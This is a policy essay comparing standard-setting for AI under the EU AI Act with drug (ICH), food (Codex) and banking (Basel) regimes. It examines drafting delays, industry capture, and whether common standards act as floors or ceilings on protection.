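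The standard on risk management is further behind. Its public consultation was due in February 2025 but opened in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. If the Commission then needs three months to approve it, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have about five months to use it before the first postponed high-risk duties start in December 2027.

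The work has taken so long partly because the committee, JTC 21, is very large. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 experts contribute through five working groups and national bodies, and that the standards depend on one another. JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported in 2024 that members had found it hard to agree even on which standards to write and how much each should cover. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, describes heated disputes over working methods and participation. Smith also blames limited resources and legal requirements that no international standard had covered before.

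AI itself is also difficult to standardize. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a standard normally describes a method that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. This is hard with AI models because their answers vary and their developers keep updating them. Companies also often use data that others collected and documented badly.

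In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, asking JTC 21 to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowing a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. This is a reasonable trade-off if the next version arrives soon, but companies will certify their systems against the first version in the meantime.

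Drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models began at the end of September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late. Roughly 1,000 people and organizations took part here too, but a small group of independent chairs decided the wording, and the text did not need to pass a vote of national standards bodies. The code also had less legal weight, because only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. Codex texts likewise became harder to agree on once they carried more legal weight.

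Work on harmonised standards for the largest models has not begun. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take legal effect in June 2030.

### A five-year text and a five-month model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*) and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). If a committee had begun a testing standard on the day of the June launch, it might have needed five years, about as long as ICH took to rewrite Good Clinical Practice. At one new version every five months, twelve more would come out by the time the committee finished.

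How much delay matters depends on the rule. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights will make as much sense for the twelfth version of the model as for the first, but a list of questions about hacking may be useless by the third version because the model answers them all correctly. The delays of food and drug regulators are therefore a serious warning about tests and thresholds, and a milder one about definitions, report formats and deadlines.

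Definitions and formats should also be quicker to agree on. A few governments with competent testing institutes could probably write a common incident report form in a year or two, because voters care little about its layout. A threshold for stopping a release would take longer because, like the Basel floor on models, it would cost some countries' companies more than others. Without a crisis, three to five years looks optimistic for that threshold.

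A crisis could shorten that time, but not every alarming event is enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel but not on what would trigger it. The network of government AI institutes had taken 20 months to produce joint guidance on the simplest kind of test. If a worse incident happened now, governments would be very willing to act but would have few finished methods to adopt. Drafting thresholds and tests before a crisis would therefore be useful even if no government accepted them yet.

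### Rules that can keep up

One proposed remedy is to write process standards without thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai favour general standards for what a company must test, record and monitor, with separate documents setting acceptable results for each sector. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for moderating comments could be disastrous in one for diagnosing disease. The draft European standard on risk management already works this way. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* notes, does not specify acceptable levels.

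Process standards seem to last. Good Clinical Practice covers how companies must run a trial but not how well a drug must work, which helps explain how it survived for 20 years. But leaving out thresholds has not made the European standards quick to write, and it leaves the most important decision to the company. The scheme works only if somebody writes the sector documents, and nobody is responsible for writing them for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

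Scheduled revision is a modest improvement. Codex lists a pesticide for review if its experts have not examined it for 15 years, and California will review its definitions of frontier AI every year. But a schedule guarantees only that people will meet. The rat revision had a timetable and still finished almost five years late. Governments could go further by making each threshold expire unless they renewed it, which would put pressure on those who liked the existing rule. But expiry would also give a country that wanted no threshold a reason to stall until the date passed.

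A third approach puts stable principles in the main text and technical details in annexes that can change separately. ICH did this when it rewrote its Good Clinical Practice guideline. The principles and the annex on ordinary trials took effect in the EU in July 2025, and an annex on less traditional designs will follow on 15 January 2027, according to Pharmya's *EMA releases ICH E6 (R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*. Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025) says ICH may add more annexes as trial methods change. The unfinished annex did not delay the rest. But ICH's members still have to agree on each annex, so this approach saves less time when the disagreement is over an annex.

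Shipping adopted a faster method in 1974. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had accepted it. Governments were slow to accept, and none of the amendments adopted from 1966 to 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 treaty, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The process can take as little as 18 months.

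An AI agreement could copy this for its testing methods, with the government institutes proposing each update. Eighteen months would still cover three or four releases of a leading model, but that is far better than twelve. Thresholds would be harder. The shipping rule gives a veto to the countries that own most of the ships, and an AI version would probably need to do the same for those that own most of the computing power. The United States might hold that veto alone.

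## Who writes the standards

Governments cast the deciding votes in most standards bodies, but companies often supply the experts, the data and much of the first draft. The number of industry participants, which critics usually cite as evidence of regulatory capture, isn't enough to show whether capture has occurred. A toxicologist from a pesticide company may be there because the company ran the only studies, and companies sometimes want a strict rule because they already meet it and their rivals do not.

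### Telling capture from presence

Showing that standard-setters serve the industry they should control requires comparing the final rule with the first proposal and explaining the difference. Commain (2022), in a doctoral thesis on bank capital rules, credited lobbyists with influence only if the rule had changed, they had asked for the change, and a causal path connected their lobbying to the change.

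Capture requires more than influence, because influence can be harmless. Suppose drug companies persuade regulators to drop an animal test that never detects anything. Patients are as safe as before. But if the test did detect harm, dropping it moved the rule away from its stated purpose, and the critics have a reasonable argument that the regulators were captured.

Companies can influence a committee by holding seats on it, funding its running costs, or providing expertise it can't find elsewhere. They can also get an early say in what it works on, and regulators may have worked for these companies or may hope to. A rule that only regulators may vote addresses the influence that comes from seats, but not the other kinds.

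### ICH before and after its reforms

For ICH's first 25 years, drug companies had several of these channels at once. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin 2018) describes the arrangement, drawing on documents and 26 interviews. The three regulators and three industry associations each had two seats on the steering committee. If they could not agree, they voted, and industry held half the votes, so companies could block a guideline but not pass one over the regulators' objections. Industry representatives could also propose topics and chair the groups that wrote the texts. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers & Associations housed ICH's secretariat in its Geneva head office and initially paid for it.

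In 2012 the steering committee gave regulators the final say on adopting guidelines, according to ICH's own history, and ICH stopped industry representatives from chairing the groups that wrote them. In 2015 ICH became an association whose rules let only regulators vote on guidelines, and membership fees replaced the industry's funding. The FDA contributed $500,000 a year for five years. An American industry representative called the shift "appropriate" and thought it should have come sooner. The companies may have accepted the criticism or expected to lose little.

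Wiktorowicz and colleagues doubted that the reforms had changed the balance of power, because industry still helps write the technical document and comments on it before regulators do. Academic epidemiologists, public drug insurers and consumer groups have no part in ICH's decisions.

Critics often cite shorter toxicology tests as an example of regulatory capture at ICH. Apart from those tests, the best candidate is the monitoring of side effects after a drug goes on sale. European politicians demanded better monitoring after companies withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 and the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. Two British regulators advised large studies with academic specialists. But under the European standard that followed, the drug's maker designs and runs the monitoring plan, and the regulator approves it. Specialists complained that ICH had adopted the idea before anyone had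 tested it.

This outcome suits companies and serves the stated purpose less well than independent studies would. But it is hard to show that industry pressure caused it, because European regulators already worked in partnership with companies at home. An interviewee from NICE, the British body that assesses treatments, said that "we rely overwhelmingly on manufacturers' information anyway". ICH may have copied its members' existing practices. The FDA, under pressure from Congress, also pays independent researchers to search health records for side effects, so a regulator could still do more than the common guideline required.

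### Counting delegates at Codex

Only governments vote at Codex, but they can put company employees on their delegations. In 1993 *Cracking the Codex*, a report by British campaigners, counted the participants at two years of committee meetings, and Avery (1993) summarised the results in *Diet for a Corporate Planet*. Industry supplied 81% of the non-government people on national delegations, and public interest groups supplied 1%. Nestlé had 30 experts on delegations, and only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more people.

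Later researchers have found similar proportions. *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* gives figures for two committees in 2019, which appear below with the older ones.

| Codex meetings | Industry's share of all participants |
|---|---|
| All committees, 1989–91 | 26% |
| Pesticide residues, 1989–91 | One third |
| Additives and contaminants, 1989–91 | 41% |
| Nutrition, 1989–91 | 47% |
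| Nutrition, 2019 | More than 40% |
| Labelling, 2019 | One third |

Little seems to have changed on the nutrition committee in 30 years, though the counts may define industry slightly differently. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) covers the labelling committee between 2016 and 2023, when it was writing guidelines for front-of-pack nutrition labels. An average meeting had about 34 industry people on national delegations and two from civil society groups. Health ministries supplied only 13.5% of delegation members. Industry made up 84% of the observers, who can speak but not vote. Commercial participants favoured labels with positive messages, such as "low in salt", and opposed warnings about high sugar.

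These figures show that companies had access, but they don't measure its effect on outcomes. The hormone disputes offer better evidence of that, though it is mixed. Codex narrowly adopted the beef hormone limits that producers wanted. But it put the milk hormone limits on hold in the late 1990s because enough governments objected, even though JECFA had judged the residues harmless. The American delegation would probably have supported both hormones even without company representatives, since the United States exports beef.

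A company gains most from a seat on a national delegation when the government has no strong view of its own. On average, six countries at each labelling meeting sent delegations that were at least half industry people. Each of those countries has one vote, the same as the United States. The 2012 vote on ractopamine passed by 69 to 67, so it would have been a tie if one delegation had switched sides.

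### The fight over Basel II

Banks have never had a vote on the Basel Committee, so they had to influence Basel II in other ways. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that the largest banks got their way because they reached the regulators first. Their main lobby was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of big American and European banks. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, helped found the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the Basel II negotiations, was a close friend of the IIF's managing director. The IIF set up a group to advise on the new accord before negotiations started.

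In 1997 the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large banks, asked regulators to let banks use their own models to decide how much capital a loan needed. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve were sceptical, and the Basel Committee's first proposal, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. By the middle of 2000 every member supported it, and the second draft in 2001 set it out in detail. Smaller banks began to object only after that. An official of an American community banking association recalled that by then the approach was "already set in stone". When five large developing countries protested in 2002, William McDonough, the committee's chairman, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

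Lall compares what the Basel Committee first proposed on four issues with what the lobbies wanted and what they got.

| Issue | Early proposal | What the lobbies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | Use ratings from outside agencies | Let large banks use their own models | Large banks may use their own models |
| Credit derivatives | An extra capital charge | No charge | Committee dropped the charge in 2001 |
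| Trading losses | One standard formula | Let banks use their own models | Committee accepted models in 1996, and Basel II kept them |
| Securities made from pools of loans | Weights based on outside ratings | Lower weights for rated securities | Lower weights |

The Committee had also publicly stated its aim of at least maintaining the overall level of capital in the banking system. American regulators then estimated that banks using their own models would need 15.5% less capital on average. In a later international study, such banks needed up to 26.7% less, while banks using the standard method needed 1.7% more.

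Lall has good evidence that the rules changed in the way big banks wanted and that the accord missed its purpose. The evidence that the banks caused the changes is weaker, because it consists mostly of the order of events, personal connections and interviews. Regulators also had their own reasons to consider models, because banks were exploiting Basel I's crude risk weights.

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reached a milder conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access but did not always gain influence, and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. It found that their success depended heavily on whether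 businesses opposed one another.

Lall and Young could both be right about the cases they examined. Lall set out to explain why the accord failed, so that study mostly covers cases the banks won. To decide between the two accounts, a researcher would need a list of all the disputed issues, including those the banks lost, and a record of each regulator's position on them. If good evidence changed regulators' minds, it should have done so in every country, but if regulators were protecting their own banks, their positions should differ according to which banks stood to lose.

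*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) covers the positions that regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan took on 30 issues in Basel II and Basel III. The positions came from speeches, official documents and leaks to a trade publication. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if its country's largest banks opposed it. The effect was stronger when the rule threatened only the home banks and foreign banks were neutral.

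Smaller banks had no such effect, even in countries where together they were more important than the big ones. This weakens the most innocent explanation, that regulators were simply protecting their national economies. The effect was strongest among regulators who had worked at large banks. Public positions sometimes changed quickly. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, the head of banking supervision at Germany's central bank, called a floor on banks' models "a reasonable approach". Thirteen months later he said one of Germany's aims was not to have one.

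Haselmann and colleagues found that the Basel Committee diluted 11 of the 30 proposals. This supports both Lall's view that the largest banks could change the rules and Young's view that they often could not. Lall has elsewhere defined capture as "de facto control" of regulators, which seems too strong for a committee that kept most of its proposals. Haselmann and colleagues admit that they cannot fully separate the possible motives.

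Their study shows why the Basel Committee is vulnerable even if most of its members are independent. It decides by consensus, so one regulator can hold up a rule for the sake of one bank. Suppose that each of 28 countries has only a 5% chance of opposing a rule on behalf of its banks, and that their decisions are unrelated. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76%.

In practice a small country's objection may not stop anything, but the United States, Germany and France have all had large banks to defend.

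### Companies in the AI committees

Governments also have large AI companies to defend. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the EU's AI Act for the most general AI models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Mistral was based in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. The EU kept binding rules, so the companies did not get all they wanted.

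The best-known count of who writes the European standards for high-risk AI comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report identified 143 participants in JTC 21, the committee writing the standards. Of these, 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% were academics, and 9% came from civil society (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). More than 1,000 experts contribute to the work in some way, so these 143 may not be typical.

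Few outsiders can check whether JTC 21 is balanced, because its list of participants is not public. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The European Commission replied that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. Seven Commission officials observe the committee but do not vote or draft its texts. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the secrecy of the committee's membership and minutes remained an important issue. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* records that Anjinho closed the case in November without finding maladministration. That finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether the committee is balanced.

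The Commission reviews each standard before it gains legal effect. Its refusal to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, which companies already use, is some evidence against capture. But JTC 21's working drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot trace a provision from the first proposal to the last, as Lall did for banking rules.

The emergency measures of October 2025 may also have helped the best-resourced participants. CEN-CENELEC said the small group finishing the late drafts would consist of "already-active experts". Unions and consumer groups can rarely pay someone to attend every meeting, so they were less likely to have an expert who qualified. Smaller banks objected to Basel II late in the process, and letting a standard skip its formal vote removes a late opportunity to object.

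Companies had a more visible part in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent chairs wrote it, but they held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow it. Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies they named.

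The first draft, in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, but the final code requires companies to assess four. Large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research are no longer listed separately. This could be the result of lobbying or a sensible decision to concentrate on the gravest dangers. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted.

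### When the regulated propose the regulator

AI companies are also designing the institutions that would oversee them. OpenAI belongs to the ISO/IEC committee on AI and to a consortium led by NIST. It helped to found the Appia Foundation and, in 2023, joined Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in setting up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. In Lall's account of Basel II, the banks that got involved first had the most influence. AI companies are likewise involved early in setting global standards.

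In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in the United States. An analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, pointed out that many of the plan's requirements depend on tests that do not exist yet. Government testers would develop them with the companies whose models would be tested. The testers would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. The plan also relies on private assessors, although there are only about five leading developers and a government team might be faster and more independent.

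Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The disagreement is a good sign if Young is right that business conflict affects lobbying success. A standards body that hears from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and some smaller developers will at least get conflicting advice. The risk is greater on points where the developers agree, such as keeping their trade secrets out of public reports.

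### The knowledge inside the companies

Industry's defence of its role in writing standards has hardly changed since 1993. A pesticide trade association told Avery that industry provided almost all the data Codex's experts used, so the two obviously needed to talk directly. Marvin Norcross, an American delegate, said that many scientists on the US delegation were there for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". The argument is stronger for AI because only the developer can see an unreleased model, its training data and the records of how its own staff use it. A standard written without that knowledge might require tests that don't work.

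A company can supply information without voting on the standard or drafting it. AI regulators could also become less dependent on companies than drug regulators are. A government can't easily repeat a clinical trial with thousands of patients, but it can run its own tests on an AI model in a few weeks if the developer gives it access. Drug regulators also have some choice in how much they rely on companies' analyses. Among the agencies Wiktorowicz and colleagues compared, for several decades only the American and Japanese ones re-analysed companies' trial data, while European and Canadian officials relied mainly on summaries.

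Governments still need people who know what to look for, and many of them come from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His background is not evidence of bias, and an institute that refused to hire people like him would be much worse at its job. But the findings about former bankers are a reason to keep such hires away from decisions about their old employers.

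### What the safeguards can do

Limiting votes to regulators is worthwhile because it removes the industry veto that ICH once had. But the Basel Committee had this safeguard throughout the Basel II negotiations, and the banks still got much of what they wanted. By the time regulators vote, they have spent years on a draft and would find it hard to start again. For AI, involving independent scientists and consumer groups in writing the first draft would probably help more.

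Outsiders need money to take part in writing standards. ICH's membership fees ended its dependence on a trade federation, but they do not pay for outsiders to take part. Codex has a trust fund for poorer countries, which paid for about 90 representatives in 2004, according to *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*. Richer countries still attended the nutrition committee more often in the following decade. Public funding for AI standards would need to cover outsiders' salaries as well as their travel, since developers can assign staff to a committee for years.

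Separate risk assessors, like those at Codex, make capture easier to notice. If JECFA finds a residue safe and governments still refuse to set a limit, everyone can see that they are deciding on other grounds. It is just as visible when companies push for a limit above the safe level. But the assessors rely on industry's studies, a weakness that a panel of AI scientists could partly avoid by running its own tests.

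Openness would have the fewest drawbacks. Researchers could compare regulators' positions with those of their banks only because somebody leaked the regulators' positions. An AI standards body could publish its members' employers, each draft and the reason for each important change. Companies would object that this exposed trade secrets or dangerous details. The body could withhold those, but it would have no such reason to withhold the names of members' employers.

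## Whether common standards are weaker than the rules they replace

Critics of harmonization expect common standards to be weak even when no company takes part in the negotiations. If every government must agree, they argue, the most permissive one can hold out until the text suits it. Whether this reduces protection anywhere depends on how the common standard affects countries that already had stricter rules.

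### One limit, read as a floor and as a ceiling

Suppose four countries limit a drug residue in meat, with a lower limit being stricter. Country A allows none, B allows 10 units, C allows 20 and D allows 50. They then agree on a common limit of 20. If that limit is a floor on strictness, a country may be stricter than 20 but not laxer, and if it is a ceiling, the reverse is true.

| Country | Limit before | 20 as a floor | 20 as a ceiling | Exactly 20 for all |
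|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 20 |

The floor requires only D to tighten its limit, while the ceiling requires only A and B to loosen theirs. If all four must adopt exactly 20, the average limit stays the same, but consumers in A lose some protection.

The lowest-common-denominator argument is incomplete. If D can veto a floor, the floor will be 50 and every country will keep its current rule, so the agreement will be useless but won't lower protection anywhere. A common standard lowers protection only if it also acts as a ceiling, or if A and B voluntarily relax their rules because their farmers ask why they face a stricter rule than everyone else.

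### Shorter and fewer animal tests

ICH guidelines mostly limit how much testing regulators require. ICH cannot forbid a regulator to ask for extra tests, but a regulator that kept asking for them would defeat the purpose of joining. Before ICH, American and Japanese regulators expected companies to dose animals for twelve months to look for long-term damage, while European regulators accepted six. In 1998 ICH adopted Europe's six months for rodents and chose nine months for dogs and other non-rodents, though Europe continued to accept six for non-rodents. Wiktorowicz and colleagues list one jurisdiction that required 18 months before ICH and six afterwards.

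Abraham and Reed argue in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* that regulators and companies used the language of innovation to justify lower safety standards. They find the promised benefit to patients, access to more new drugs, highly implausible. ICH relied on reviews of past studies, in which the extra six months of rodent testing had rarely revealed anything important.

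The dispute over cancer tests offers better evidence, because researchers measured how well the new tests worked. At ICH in the 1990s, companies and European regulators wanted to drop the two-year mouse study and rely on rats alone. The FDA refused, arguing that the drugs most dangerous to people are those that cause cancer in more than one species. A 1997 compromise let companies replace the mouse study with a six-month test in mice genetically engineered to develop tumours quickly. ICH's experts acknowledged that nobody had validated these mice for this purpose.

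For *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, the sociologists John Abraham and Rachel Ballinger interviewed 53 people about what happened next. Thirty companies provided the core funding for a $35 million validation programme, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The programme tested 21 chemicals, only six of which cause cancer in people. Of the 32 mouse tests of those six, 17 correctly showed a cancer risk, nine missed it and six were unclear. The mice were much better at clearing harmless chemicals. They cleared 82% of those that cause cancer in rodents but not in people, and all of those that cause it in neither. Companies therefore had little reason to fear false alarms, which were what they most wanted to check for.

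Companies then favoured the type of mouse that rarely raised an alarm. By the mid-2000s it had given one positive result in 17 applications to the FDA and none in five to the European agency, although most of the FDA drugs it cleared had caused tumours in rats. Another type gave positive results for 60% of the drugs tested on it, and companies seldom chose it. Regulators responded by recommending groups of 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15. If a drug causes tumours in 5% of animals, the chance of seeing even one is

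1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54% with 15 animals, and 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72% with 25.

With the 50 animals of the old two-year study, it is 92%. The engineered mice were supposed to make up for their smaller numbers by developing tumours more readily, but the validation results only weakly supported this.

European regulators reply that the old tests were poor guides to human risk. In *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals*, van der Laan, Andersson and colleagues point out that mice often develop tumours without any drug, and that some drugs cause liver tumours in mice through a mechanism that probably does not matter in people. They also doubt the FDA's argument about two species when a drug does not damage DNA. Several antipsychotics cause tumours in both rats and mice, but through the same pharmacological effect, so the second species adds little information.

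In 2022 ICH went further and let companies skip the two-year rat study if other data could show that it would add nothing. Regulators had first asked companies to predict the results of rat studies, and received 48 submissions. The predictions were very accurate for drugs that companies expected to be harmless in both rats and people, but less accurate for drugs they expected to cause tumours only in rats.

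ICH clearly reduced the testing that companies must do and accepted a weak substitute before anyone had checked it, but it is unknown whether more patients got cancer as a result. Cancer can take decades to appear, and clinical trials are too short to detect it. Neither the critics nor the regulators compare cancer rates among patients who took drugs approved before and after 1997, and the prediction exercise compared forecasts with results in rats, not people.

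But the least strict regulators got only part of what they wanted. In 1997 the FDA kept testing in a second species. In 2022 the European regulators wanted to end two-year mouse studies, but under the final text a company that skips the rat study is still expected to run either a six-month or a two-year test in mice.

### Ractopamine

Codex limits are easier to compare because they are numbers. Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner meat, and high enough doses affect the human heart. In 2004 JECFA set a safe daily intake from a study of human volunteers, in which the highest dose with no effect on the heart was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight (FAO, 2010). JECFA divided this by ten to allow for differences between people, and by another five to protect sensitive people and allow for the small sample. The result was 1.34 micrograms per kilogram, which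 JECFA rounded down to 1.

A 60-kilogram adult could therefore safely take in 60 micrograms a day. JECFA recommended limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. It calculated that a person eating meat with residues at those limits would take in about 50 micrograms a day, and gave nine micrograms as a more realistic figure. JECFA confirmed the limits in 2006.

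The European Commission asked its own food safety agency, EFSA, to check. In 2009 EFSA concluded that the volunteer study could not support a safe daily intake. The study had only six volunteers, according to a reprint of the opinion by the trade site Engormix. The two groups of experts agreed that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer, but disagreed about whether a safety factor can make up for having so little data.

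China objected on different grounds, because its consumers eat lungs, stomachs and intestines, for which JECFA had recommended no limits. A study in Wuhan found higher residues in the lungs than in the liver or kidneys, and the lung residues were still detectable nine days after the pigs stopped eating the drug. JECFA reviewed the Chinese data in 2010, but its work on a limit for lungs was still pending in 2012. A common limit may protect people less well in a country whose diet the experts did not have in mind.

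When the Codex Alimentarius Commission met in Rome in July 2012, proposed limits on a veterinary growth-promoting drug had been at the final step of approval for two years. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot, a procedure the EU's observer had protested against in the hormones dispute. Delegates voted 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to proceed to a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven abstained on the final vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

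*Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci 2012) predicted that the vote would make it easier for the United States to challenge zero-tolerance rules on ractopamine in the EU, China and Taiwan, and that the WTO would probably rule against them. No such ruling has followed, and the EU and China have kept their bans. China promised a risk assessment of the drug in a 2020 trade deal but had not completed one by July 2026, according to the National Pork Producers Council, an American lobby (NPPC 2026). American farmers who want to sell pork to China must raise the pigs without ractopamine and keep the meat separate, and since 2015 they have also had to send a laboratory certificate with it.

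Taiwan, which is not a member of Codex, loosened its rules. Within weeks of the vote, its legislature cleared the way for beef containing residues, and the government allowed pork with residues in 2021, after years of American pressure. The largest importers kept a limit of zero, while Taiwan, a smaller importer that depended on the United States for its defence, moved to the common limit.

The argument resumed over zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle. In 2012 the EU had opposed even asking JECFA to study it, saying it would block residue limits anyway. In November 2022 the Codex Commission voted to advance the limits but voted against speeding them to final adoption in the same session (University of Reading, 2022). A year later Britain proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement. China supported it, but other delegations feared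 it would create "second class standards" (Leprêtre, 2024). The Commission then voted 86 to 51 to move to the final step and 88 to 49 to adopt the limits, with 11 abstentions each time. The EU said it would still refuse the meat, and China called the vote a "failure of Codex", according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

Some of the support came from developing countries that did not allow zilpaterol at home. Leprêtre notes that they wanted a Codex limit to control imported meat. The common limit raised protection where governments lacked the laboratories to set their own. It therefore gave some countries a minimum level of protection, while putting pressure on others not to be stricter.

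### Bank capital went up, down and up again

Basel standards are designed as minimum requirements. A Basel Committee working group led by Patricia Jackson of the Bank of England reported in 1999 that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988, the year of Basel I, to 11.2% in 1996. The group could not establish how much of the rise was due to Basel I, because investors and national regulators were also demanding more capital. A bank can also increase its ratio without adding capital, by replacing company loans with assets that have low risk weights.

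Basel II lowered capital requirements for banks that used their own models. From a trial run with 26 banks, American regulators estimated that requirements would fall by 15.5% on average, and by more than 26% at half of the banks. They delayed the new rules and kept their separate cap on borrowing, which they could do because Basel II set only a minimum. Most European countries had no such cap, and their largest banks could borrow far more against the same capital.

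After the financial crisis, Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the strongest kind of capital, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%. It also added a 2.5% buffer, and banks that dip into it must restrict dividends and bonuses. To avoid those restrictions, a bank needs $7 of common equity for a $100 loan to an ordinary company, up from $2. Large international banks raised their average ratio from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% at the end of 2017, both measured under the new, stricter definition. Switzerland and the United States required more of their largest banks.

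### What sets the level

| Agreement | Could a country stay stricter? | Recent crisis? | Who defended the stricter rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH long-term toxicity tests in rodents, 1998 | In theory | No | United States, Japan | Both loosened |
| ICH cancer tests, 1997 | In theory | No | United States | Loosened, but kept a second species |
| Codex ractopamine limits, 2012 | Yes, if it could justify it | No | EU, China | Both kept their bans; Taiwan loosened |
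| Basel I, 1988 | Yes | Yes, Latin American debt | United States, Britain | Capital rose |
| Basel II, 2004 | Yes | No | United States | Requirements fell for banks using models; the US kept its cap on borrowing |
| Basel III, 2010 | Yes | Yes, the worst since the 1930s | United States, Britain, Switzerland | Requirements rose |

Governments agreed on stricter bank rules after a crisis and looser ones for the largest banks in a calm period. Market power mattered most for the countries that wanted to keep strict rules. No large drug company can do without FDA approval, so the FDA could insist on a compromise over mouse testing. Exporters keep drug-free herds for China because it buys parts of the pig that few other countries want.

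Six cases are too few to show which influence matters most, and the influences overlap. A strict country with a large market can set rules stricter than the agreed maximum, while even a voluntary standard may limit how strict a small country can be.

### Are the AI texts floors?

Most international texts on AI set minimum standards that countries may exceed, partly because they require so little. The Paris Declaration has no legal force, so it cannot stop a country from going further. The Council of Europe's treaty explicitly allows parties to grant wider protection.

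Under the EU's AI Act, member states may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it, as it does for some uses of facial recognition and for laws that protect workers. The Act therefore largely sets the maximum level of restriction inside the EU, even though it is stricter than most rules outside. California's SB 53 likewise overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

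American states are freer, for now. Illinois could add yearly audits to California's model only because no higher law stopped it.

### Federal pre-emption as a ceiling

Congress could stop it through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. This need not reduce protection. If the states' limits in the example above were 10 and 20, a federal limit of 5 would tighten both, even if no state could then go further. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models might also increase protection, since no state has that power now.

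The House draft, which would suspend state laws for three years, is riskier. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the suspension would last until early 2030 and cover the first two yearly audits that Illinois requires. The effect would depend on how demanding the federally licensed auditors were. Congress could also override the state clauses that accept only an equally strict federal substitute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange.

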